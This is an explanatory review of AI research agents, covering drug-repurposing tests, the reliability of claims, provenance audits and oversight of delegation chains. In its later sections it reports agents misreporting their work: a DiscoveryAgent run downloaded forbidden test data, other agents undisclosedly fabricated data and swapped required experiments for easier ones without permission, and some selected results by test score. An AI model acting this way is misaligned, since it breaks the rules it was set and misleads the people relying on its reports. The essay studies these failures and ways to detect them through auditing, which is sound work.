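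The team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. In MOLM-13 cells the effects were mostly synergistic. In KG-1a cells, which have a mutation in the TP53 gene and resist chemotherapy, the same combinations produced a mixture of synergy and antagonism. A combination that helps against one patient's leukaemia could therefore be less effective than expected against another's, and the team says it needs to do more work to find out which features of the cells determine this. Synergy between drugs can also extend to their side effects, which cultures of leukaemia cells don't reveal.

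### Liver fibrosis: the system's choices against a researcher's

Unlike the leukaemia tests, the liver study included a comparison with a human expert. Liver fibrosis is scarring that follows long-term damage, and few treatments exist. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might involve epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. The system proposed the proteins HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1 as targets. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, chose two others from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

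The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small clusters of several human liver cell types that they grew from stem cells. The cells that make collagen, the main material of scar tissue, also produced a fluorescent protein. The team added each drug together with TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, and measured the fluorescence over the following days. They counted cells at the same time to check for toxicity.

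One HDAC inhibitor and all three BRD4 inhibitors blocked fibrosis without harming the organoids. The DNMT1 inhibitor did not work and was toxic. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets therefore worked, and neither of Peltz's two choices reduced fibrosis.

Chance alone could easily produce this split. Suppose that two of the five targets work, and that neither Co-Scientist nor Peltz is any better at finding them. There are ten equally likely ways to choose which two of the five work, and in three of these both belong to Co-Scientist's set:

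$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = \frac{3}{10}.$$

Even if all three of Co-Scientist's targets had worked and both of Peltz's had failed, the probability of getting that result by chance would have been one in ten. No result could have met the usual 5% standard, so the experiment can't show that the system chooses targets better than an expert, but it does show that Co-Scientist can propose targets worth testing.

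Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor already approved as a cancer drug, blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The figure refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, not to scarring itself. Guan and colleagues found that TGFβ had altered chromatin around 636 genes, and that vorinostat reduced that number by 91%. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced it by only 43% but still blocked fibrosis, so the chromatin figure is a poor measure of how well a drug prevents scarring.

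The idea of treating liver fibrosis with vorinostat wasn't entirely new. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents and suppressed the liver cells that turn into scar-producing cells. Co-Scientist picked out a neglected drug from a small number of papers, which is the kind of useful result a repurposing search is supposed to produce.

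Co-Scientist also recommended ways to study how the drugs work, including measuring gene activity in single cells and mapping the open regions of chromatin. The team did both, and the single-cell measurements produced data from more than 600,000 cells. They found that three drugs with known effects on fibrosis also worked. The five drugs differed in which cells they affected, but all reduced the number of scar-producing cells.

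### A gene-transfer mechanism found twice

In the third test, the laboratory work came first. José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. A phage usually infects a narrow range of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs occur in quite different species.

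According to Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the Imperial team tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered, because a new hypothesis might take years to check. Their unpublished experiments had shown that the shells can attach to tails from various phages, and that each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. In two days, Co-Scientist produced a list of hypotheses with the right one at the top. Gottweis and colleagues say it reached this hypothesis "independently", with minimal background information.

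"Independently" overstates what Co-Scientist did. In 2023 the same team had published a paper on how this family of elements spreads by taking phage tails, and Co-Scientist had that paper. Since the role of tails was already known, the system only had to infer that a greater variety of tails could explain the greater range of hosts. Levey also lists among the system's sources private documents that people had submitted. The researchers supplied the question too, and a well-chosen question can rule out most wrong answers.

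Penadés is quoted in Fanatical Futurist (2025) as saying that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and that the system put them together. He also says that his team tried other AI systems, but none found the answer, and some failed even when they had the paper describing it. Penadés had received no funding from Google.

His reply is a fair defence of the result as a synthesis of published work, since many useful hypotheses combine known facts. The comparison with other systems would be stronger with a record of which models the team used, what each one could read, and how many attempts it had. One success on one chosen question is also little evidence of how often Co-Scientist would be right on others.

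The contrast between two days and years of research is misleading too. The Imperial team spent part of those years on experiments that established the answer, and Co-Scientist did none of those experiments. Without them, its top hypothesis would have been one of several plausible ideas. Penadés has said that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team started work on one that it had never considered. That follow-up is a better test of the system, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

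### Robin: a loop through people

In these three cases, people interpreted the laboratory results. Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also relies on people to run experiments, but it analyses the data and uses its findings to propose the next round. *Nature* published the work as *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine credits both systems with closing the loop between hypotheses and data analysis. That description fits Robin much better than it fits Co-Scientist's published tests.

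*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes three specialised agents. Crow searches the literature and writes short reports, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code. The system uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

A user starts Robin with the name of a disease. The team chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of irreversible sight loss. It damages the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells. RPE cells engulf and digest worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, but they do this less well in people with the disease.

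Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a way to test drugs on cells. An LLM judge compared the ten proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one was to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each drug, and a second round of paired comparisons ranked the drugs.

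The researchers tested the top five candidates, including a combination of two compounds. Robin had suggested feeding the cells pieces of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that light up in the acid inside a cell's digestive compartments, because these were available. The beads make it easy to count how much a cell has swallowed, but they test the treatment less directly, because a cell that takes in more beads may not digest more retinal debris.

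Finch's analysis found that Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. The drug blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in treated cells. The team did so, and Finch found that ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, had become three times as active. This makes ABCA1 a possible drug target, but the increased activity doesn't show that the gene contributes to the drug's effect. Researchers could test this by blocking ABCA1 and checking whether the drug still increases phagocytosis.

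In the next round Robin proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japanese regulators have approved for glaucoma. Robin used the first result to choose later candidates, which shows the feedback loop working. Most drug researchers would also try a close relative of a drug that had just worked. A comparison with ten drugs from the original list would show how much the feedback helped.

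### Two analyses of the same cells

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while people who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found a benefit, but a drug developer would react very differently to the two figures.

The data came from flow cytometry, in which a machine passes cells through a laser one at a time and records how much light each scatters and emits. An analyst has to set boundaries, called gates, to exclude debris, dead cells and cells that are stuck together, and then choose a summary measure. Two defensible analyses can disagree widely because they use different measures. In an invented example, the share of cells brighter than some threshold rises from 2% to 15%, a 7.5-fold increase, while the average brightness of all the cells rises from 100 to 175 units, a 1.75-fold increase.

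Separate runs of Finch make different choices when analyzing the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and combine the results. In the gene-activity study, Ghareeb and colleagues used eight runs and reported the genes that more than half of the runs had identified. As with voting among agents, this reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares. A better safeguard is for people to set the gates and the summary measure before anyone sees which samples received the drug.

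The developers acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on prompts from experts in the type of data it analyses. This qualifies their statement that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and figures in the main text of the preprint. People also turned Robin's outlines into laboratory procedures, replaced the material the cells were meant to engulf, ran the experiments, and formatted the figures.

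### How new and how fast

Ghareeb and colleagues say ripasudil is a novel candidate because nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. One paper in Robin's own search had shown that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors. The new parts are the connection between that finding and a treatment for the dry form, and the choice of a drug already used in human eyes.

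This kind of novelty is modest but practical. It is also hard to verify, because a search can miss a patent, a conference abstract or a paper behind a paywall. It would be fairer to have specialists who had no part in the project search for earlier proposals.

To argue that an AI system could save time, the preprint lists drugs that gained a second use long after the key insight was published, with gaps of 5 years for leucovorin, 10 for dabrafenib, 13 for KarXT and 22 for ketamine. It implies that a system that reads everything could have made these connections sooner. But the list includes only ideas that succeeded. The literature at the time also contained many equally plausible ideas that would have failed, and a system would have proposed some of those too.

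Co-Scientist produces its first ideas within 15 minutes, according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* How much time such a system saves over a whole project depends on how much of the project is reading and analysis. If those take two months and laboratory work takes six, a system that does the reading and analysis in a day shortens the project by only about a quarter. The larger gain would come from avoiding unproductive experiments, and measuring it requires comparing projects that used the system with projects that didn't.

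### Robots that run the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one without waiting for a person. The idea is older than language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses from a computer model of yeast metabolism and tested them by growing yeast. Adam identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in the cell.

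Boiko and colleagues' Coscientist brought a language model into this kind of work in 2023. GPT-4 searched the web and the equipment's documentation and wrote the code that controlled a liquid-handling robot. The system carried out two types of reaction for joining carbon atoms, and chemical analysis confirmed that it had made the intended products. People still moved the sample plates between machines by hand. Because the reactions were already well known, the experiment tested whether a language model could plan and run laboratory work, not whether it could discover anything. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* counts Coscientist and ChemCrow among the studies that helped define autonomous discovery as a field.

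The most recent system builds on Eve, a robot that Ross King developed after Adam for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. They gave the system existing knowledge about brewer's yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system selects questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its hypotheses. The study appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* as *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

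Yeast suits this arrangement because it grows in hours and costs little, and robots can handle hundreds of cultures on a single plate. A loop that takes two days could in principle run about 180 times a year, while one that depends on aged motor neurons could run about twice. The Chalmers design would therefore gain much less from automation in most research on human disease.

King says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. The researchers also chose the organism and supplied the system's starting knowledge. The university's announcement leaves out what the discoveries were and how many hypotheses failed, so it supports the claim that the loop runs, but readers can't judge from it how well the system chooses what to test.

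### When the loop runs but the claim fails

A robot can complete every step and still produce a false finding. Suppose the software commands a robot to dispense 50 microlitres of a nutrient, but a partly blocked tip delivers only 20. The yeast grows slowly because it lacks the nutrient, but the system infers that a deleted gene was important for growth. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between what the software commanded, what happened to the sample, and what the instrument recorded.

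They also distinguish three connections that a physical research system needs. Operational closure means that the experiment carried out is the one intended. Epistemic closure means that the result changes a belief or the choice of the next experiment. Evidential closure means that the record supports the claim. In the example, the blocked tip breaks operational closure, and the system then updates its beliefs from an experiment that did not run as planned. Xu and colleagues review 28 systems on this basis. They class Co-Scientist as software and record any laboratory follow-up separately.

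In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that their robotic laboratory had made around 40 new inorganic materials. The machines worked, but the claim failed when a group of chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London, re-examined the data. They concluded that none of the materials was new and argued that the automated analysis of X-ray patterns had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

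Faster testing makes confirmation more important, because a system that tests many hypotheses will collect many false positives. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, an experiment that detects 80% of true effects and gives a false positive for 5% of false hypotheses would produce 40 true findings and about 48 false ones. More than half of the findings would be wrong. Repeating the experiment on all the positive results would leave 32 true findings and two or three false ones.

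That improvement depends on the errors being independent. A badly calibrated instrument will give the same wrong reading twice. Xu and colleagues therefore record separately whether researchers repeated a test or confirmed it with a different kind of measurement. For A-Lab's materials, making the same powder again and running the same software on its X-ray pattern would have repeated the mistake.

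### From cells to patients

Experiments on cells can show that a drug reaches its target and has an effect at a given concentration, and they can rule out many bad ideas cheaply. They don't show whether a patient's body will absorb the drug, how long it will stay in the blood, or what it will do to other organs. Binimetinib, the clearest example in these studies, inhibited leukaemia cells at 2 nM but had already given disappointing results in a trial. Gottweis and colleagues describe their cell tests as a viability check that can't replace preclinical and clinical work. They add that the tissue around a cancer can make it resistant in ways that tests on isolated cells don't reveal.

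Organoids come closer to a real organ. Guan and colleagues' version has several types of liver cell and forms thick collagen fibres, which earlier cultures could not form. But it has no immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. The team also added the drugs at the same time as the signal that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent fibrosis, but most patients already have scar tissue when doctors diagnose them. The next laboratory test should therefore let the organoids scar first and add vorinostat afterwards.

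Animal studies could then examine dose, toxicity and immune response, although Guan and colleagues caution that fibrosis develops differently across species. Many drugs that looked promising at this stage have failed in people because they were unsafe or didn't work. Vorinostat has the advantage that cancer patients have taken it without signs of liver injury. But people with fibrosis might need it for years, and side effects that cancer patients accept may be too much for them.

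Ripasudil is at an earlier stage. In Robin's test, the cells spent one hour with the drug and then three hours with the beads, whereas macular degeneration develops over years. Researchers would first need to reproduce the result with the retinal material in Robin's original proposal, at several doses and over longer periods, and then show that enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye, since a glaucoma treatment acts at the front. Only a clinical trial could show whether patients keep more of their sight.

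## How reliable the finished research is

A research agent's report usually makes four claims: that the software ran, that others could reproduce the result, that the evidence supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion is new. Each needs its own test. Biomni's code ran on the wearable-sensor files and would presumably give the same result again, but skin temperature readings couldn't support its conclusion about core temperature. A false conclusion can easily be new, and a correct one may already be known. Co-Scientist correctly explained how cf-PICIs spread, but the Imperial team had already found that explanation.

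Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that any piece of evidence supports claims only up to a certain strength and under certain conditions. Li proposes that a report state the strongest claim its evidence allows (the "licensed" claim) next to a stronger one it doesn't allow (the "paired non-claim"). If a multi-agent co-scientist proposes a drug candidate, a few laboratory tests may license the claim that the drug has support under the conditions of those tests, but not that it is a clinically validated treatment. For vorinostat, the licensed claim would be that it prevented fibrosis in liver organoids when researchers added it together with the scarring signal, and the paired non-claim would be that it reverses fibrosis in patients.

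Li calls the shift from a weaker claim to a stronger one "claim drift", and the evidence the stronger claim lacks "epistemic debt". A researcher can clear the debt by collecting more evidence or by weakening or narrowing the claim. The framework is conceptual and Li presents no new data, but other researchers have measured how often research systems claim more than their evidence supports.

### Accurate analyses, weaker interpretations

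Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes three or four reports. Every statement in the reports cites either code the system ran or a published paper. For the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited. The counts below are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

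| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

There were only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, they were the least reliable part, and interpretations are usually what a reader takes away from a report.

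In one run, researchers gave Kosmos unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had cooled into a state that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that cooling mainly affected nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates of the changes almost exactly matched the original team's ($R^2 = 0.998$ for 15 chemicals). It then concluded that the mice were recycling nucleotides rather than making new ones, which the data couldn't establish. As Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data recorded only the amounts present, which can't show how fast either process was running.

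Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that the findings of one run would have taken them about six months to produce. The developers' estimate of 4.1 months assumes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. Both figures measure the amount of work without subtracting the time a scientist would need to find the roughly one in five statements that are wrong.

### Choices that the paper leaves out

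A paper can also mislead because of how a system chose its data and experiments. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They ran both with language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3-mini. The task was to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues had invented this task, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

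The team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory looked at the test data during training. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a perfect rule would score only about 80%. Neither system looked at the test data during training, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, which was impossible on the data it had received. It had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one supplied, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either.

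The team then tested how each system picks the experiment to report. They gave it five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and then reversed the test scores. A sound system would choose based on the training and validation results, so its choice would stay the same. The table shows the choices in 200 trials per condition.

| System | Best experiment chosen, original scores (%) | Best chosen, reversed test scores (%) | Worst chosen, original scores (%) | Worst chosen, reversed test scores (%) |
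|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5 | 43.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 82.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Here "best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results. Both systems let test scores influence the choice, so selection inflates the scores they report.

Other choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of 945 runs, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 took 47.1% of its datasets from the easiest group when the prompt included the best earlier scores, compared with 18.0% when it didn't. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose its metrics to make its results look better. But someone who reads only the finished paper would assume there was a scientific reason for using those datasets.

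### Good engineering and rejected papers

More recent models can do most of the technical work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables meets data unlike the data it was prepared for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

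The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The papers still scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main reason was poor research design. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few of the model's internal signals and, when those didn't work, concluded that none would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The failed tests may well be reproducible, but they can't support such a general conclusion.

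Another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This is one of Li's remedies for epistemic debt, but here it left the papers with little of interest to report. Neither agent went back to design a stronger study, although both had more than half of their budget for model calls left.

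Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers a larger sample of 105 submissions from nine agents on open research problems. Every submission was incomplete or fell short of the standard set by a scientist, although the agents had no time limit and could retry up to five times. The researchers read the records of 64 attempts to find out why. Agents often treated a limited check as proof that they had finished the whole task, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. They also replaced required experiments with fewer or easier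 ones without permission.

### Whether agents revise their conclusions

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up good hypotheses because of weak evidence, but other agents keep bad ones despite strong evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs. In 26%, they revised a belief because a result had refuted it.

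In one run, an agent trying to identify a molecule retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. In another, a simulation failed because the agent had mistaken a directory for a file. The agent attributed the failure to the heating rate and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors.

According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models can calculate exactly how evidence should change a belief when the problem supplies the necessary numbers. For example, if an agent gives a hypothesis an 80% chance of being true and then gets a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 57%. Reasoning models remain consistent over ten or more pieces of data, but models answering without reasoning violate the rule. The study suggests that today's reasoning models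 may no longer need separate software to update their beliefs.

The two findings are compatible. A test question specifies which evidence matters and how much, whereas a research agent has to notice that an error message bears on its hypothesis. Most of the failures probably begin when the agent misses evidence like this, and better arithmetic won't prevent them.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent gives every hypothesis a probability and ties each change in that probability to specific evidence, so that people can check its reasoning. In three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". The agent may have been good at recognising true hypotheses, or it may have tended to stick with the ones it first rated highly. If 20 independent hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all of them would be true only about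 1% of the time. Giving the agent some plausible hypotheses that researchers already know to be false would help show which explanation is right.

Deciding in advance what would count against a hypothesis may also help. In *FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026), a system writes a certificate for each research question. The certificate names an observation that would refute the hypothesis and the assumption to change if that observation occurs. On ten topics, the system averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the best of three simplified imitations of other systems. This is weak evidence, because language models did all the scoring and nobody ran the proposed experiments. The scoring criteria also included falsifiability and a clear mechanism, which the certificate must include.

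### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts often judge whether an idea is new and promising before anyone has tried it, as they did with Co-Scientist's hypotheses. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are tried. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The agent's ideas scored higher, especially for novelty.

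Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose a topic, and the team randomly assigned them an idea within it without revealing its source. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

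| Score (1–10) | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores on each measure, but those differences were not statistically significant when the team counted each idea once. The agent's advantage therefore disappeared when people tried the ideas, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

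Scores from before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The agent's ideas that reviewers rated as more exciting before the experiments tended to be rated as less exciting afterwards. The weak correlation is a reason to put little weight on expert reviewers' novelty ratings for any system whose ideas nobody has tested, although newer models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

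### Auditing with and without the record

A provenance record is a log that links each result to the data, code, model and instruction that produced it. To measure how much such material helps in finding faults, Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check AI-generated research projects for their four types of fault. They used 200 projects for each type, half of them with the fault. People had labelled the projects beforehand, and where a fault was rare, the team planted it in the code and changed the logs to match. The table gives the share of projects that Gemini classified correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

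| Fault | Paper alone (%) | Paper, logs and code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Test data used in training | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misused metric | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Experiment chosen by its test score | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| All | 51.4 | 74.0 |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding these faults, so Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated research. Even with that material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings about it would be correct. An auditor like this can help a person decide where to look, but its warnings would be poor grounds for rejecting a paper.

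A stronger model with a well-organised record does much better. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works in rounds and saves each action with the code at that point. Separate audit agents can search this record, answer questions about it and rerun analyses.

Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars and changed 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different sets of changes. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. Without the record, the score fell to 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the false ones.

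How the record is organised also affects whether auditors catch errors. In the same test on a Kosmos project, one altered claim gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain wavelength band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found didn't give the true figure and only pointed to another file that did.

Each false claim in these tests contradicted the record, so an auditor could find it by comparing the two. That comparison would not catch an error in the record itself. For example, if a log labels skin temperature as core temperature, a report that repeats the label will match the log. Queen and colleagues likewise say that the scores measure error detection in research records, not scientific correctness.

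Researchers also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Eight participants had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-generated paper. Four had only the paper and its code. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the first. The difference is large, but the sample is very small, and the design can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the agent. More than half of the problems the second group reported did not match a planted error.

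### What scientists' steering added

In DiscoveryAgent, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the hypothesis between rounds. Queen and colleagues compared a steered run with an autonomous one on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments that measure how mutations change what a protein does. The median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.551 for the steered run's model and 0.531 for the autonomous run's. An ordinary coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, told to keep working towards the same goal, reached 0.530.

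The steered model did better on 134 of the 217 experiments, a statistically significant difference. However, the comparison involved only one scientist, who had experience in protein modelling, and one run of each kind. Two autonomous runs might also differ by 0.02, so the result is only modest evidence that steering helps.

An economist used the system to study home insurance in Florida. The agent kept trying to draw causal conclusions from survey data that could only describe what had happened, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. The final report states that the median premium rose by 83% from 2013 to 2023 and doesn't attribute the rise to any single cause. There was no run without human steering for comparison, but this kind of correction directly prevents claim drift.

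### One claim traced through its record

Queen and colleagues report that an audit of an earlier autonomous run on ProteinGym found that the system had downloaded test data against its instructions, and that its model used saved predictions from the download. They also report the repair that followed. The claim below, its score and the details of the record are invented to show the steps.

> The model predicts the effects of mutations it has never seen, with a median correlation of 0.60.

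| Step | What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the source of the number | A results table, the script that made it, and the version of the code | The auditor can repeat the calculation |
| 2. Run the script again | A median correlation of 0.60 | The software ran, and the result is reproducible |
| 3. List the script's input files | Training data and a file of saved predictions | The auditor needs to know where the predictions came from |
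| 4. Find the action that created the file | A download of ProteinGym test data in round 6 | The model had information about the mutations it was supposed to predict |
| 5. Check the instructions for that round | A ban on using test data | The download broke the rules of the test |
| 6. Search later rounds for the same file | Two more models that load it | Their scores are unreliable too |

An auditor would need more than the paper to begin. With the code, they could reach the third step and might wonder where the file came from, but they would need the log to find out.

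Queen and colleagues restored the project to its state at the end of round 5. They then blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files more strictly, and continued from round 6. A further audit found no access to test data in the later rounds. The final autonomous model scored 0.531.

The evidence now supports the narrower claim that, across ProteinGym's 217 experiments, the model's predictions for parts of the proteins withheld from training had a median correlation of 0.531 with the measurements. It does not show that the model can predict which mutations will make a patient ill. The audit also did not establish whether the method is new. The model combines scores from existing predictors, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the coding agent's, so a claim of novelty would need a separate search of the literature.

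## Human oversight when one model directs others

An audit can show what went wrong after a project ends, but stopping a mistake during the work is harder because the person instructing an orchestrator usually sees only its plan and final report. The person has to open the logs to see the workers' instructions, searches and discarded results.

### What gets lost on the way to the worker

Suppose a scientist asks for approved drugs that might reverse existing liver scarring and are safe for people with poor kidney function. The orchestrator asks a worker for "approved drugs that reduce liver fibrosis", and the worker asks another model to rank drugs by how much they lower collagen production. Each request is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but the last one omits the condition about kidney function and no longer distinguishes reversing scars from preventing them. The final report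 may still present the resulting list as an answer to the scientist's original question.

Small losses at each handover add up quickly. If each handover preserves any given condition 90% of the time, independently, a condition survives three handovers 73% of the time, and a request with five conditions arrives complete only about 21% of the time ($0.9^{15}$). The 90% figure is invented, but in Yang and Shi's customer-service tests the worker often failed to carry out the orchestrator's orders exactly.

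*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, applies a term from the study of organisations to part of this problem. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without question. A language model's zone is wide because it generally complies with any request that doesn't trigger its safety training, so each model in a chain can pass on a slightly wrong instruction.

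They want agents to question an instruction, or ask a person, when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context. A worker can do this only if it has the context. The model that ranks drugs by collagen production is given no indication that kidneys matter. Attaching the scientist's own wording to every instruction would be an easy partial remedy.

### Permissions that widen

An orchestrator may need access to a patient database, an ordering system and a laboratory robot. If it passes its credentials to a worker that summarises papers, the worker can use all three, even though it needs none of them and the scientist approved only the orchestrator's access.

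Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the authority that the subtask requires. If orchestrator A delegates to worker B, and B delegates to worker C, their permissions should satisfy

$$P_C \subseteq P_B \subseteq P_A.$$

A digital token could enforce this. One token might give read-only access to a single project folder. Each agent in the chain could add restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove any. For high-stakes work, access would last only as long as the task, and suspicious behaviour would cancel every token in the chain.

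The Model Context Protocol, through which OpenScientist connects its tools, has no built-in way to do this. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it gives a caller full use of a tool or none. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a separate design that adds a named human owner, who issues a credential to one agent for a stated permission and period and can revoke it early.

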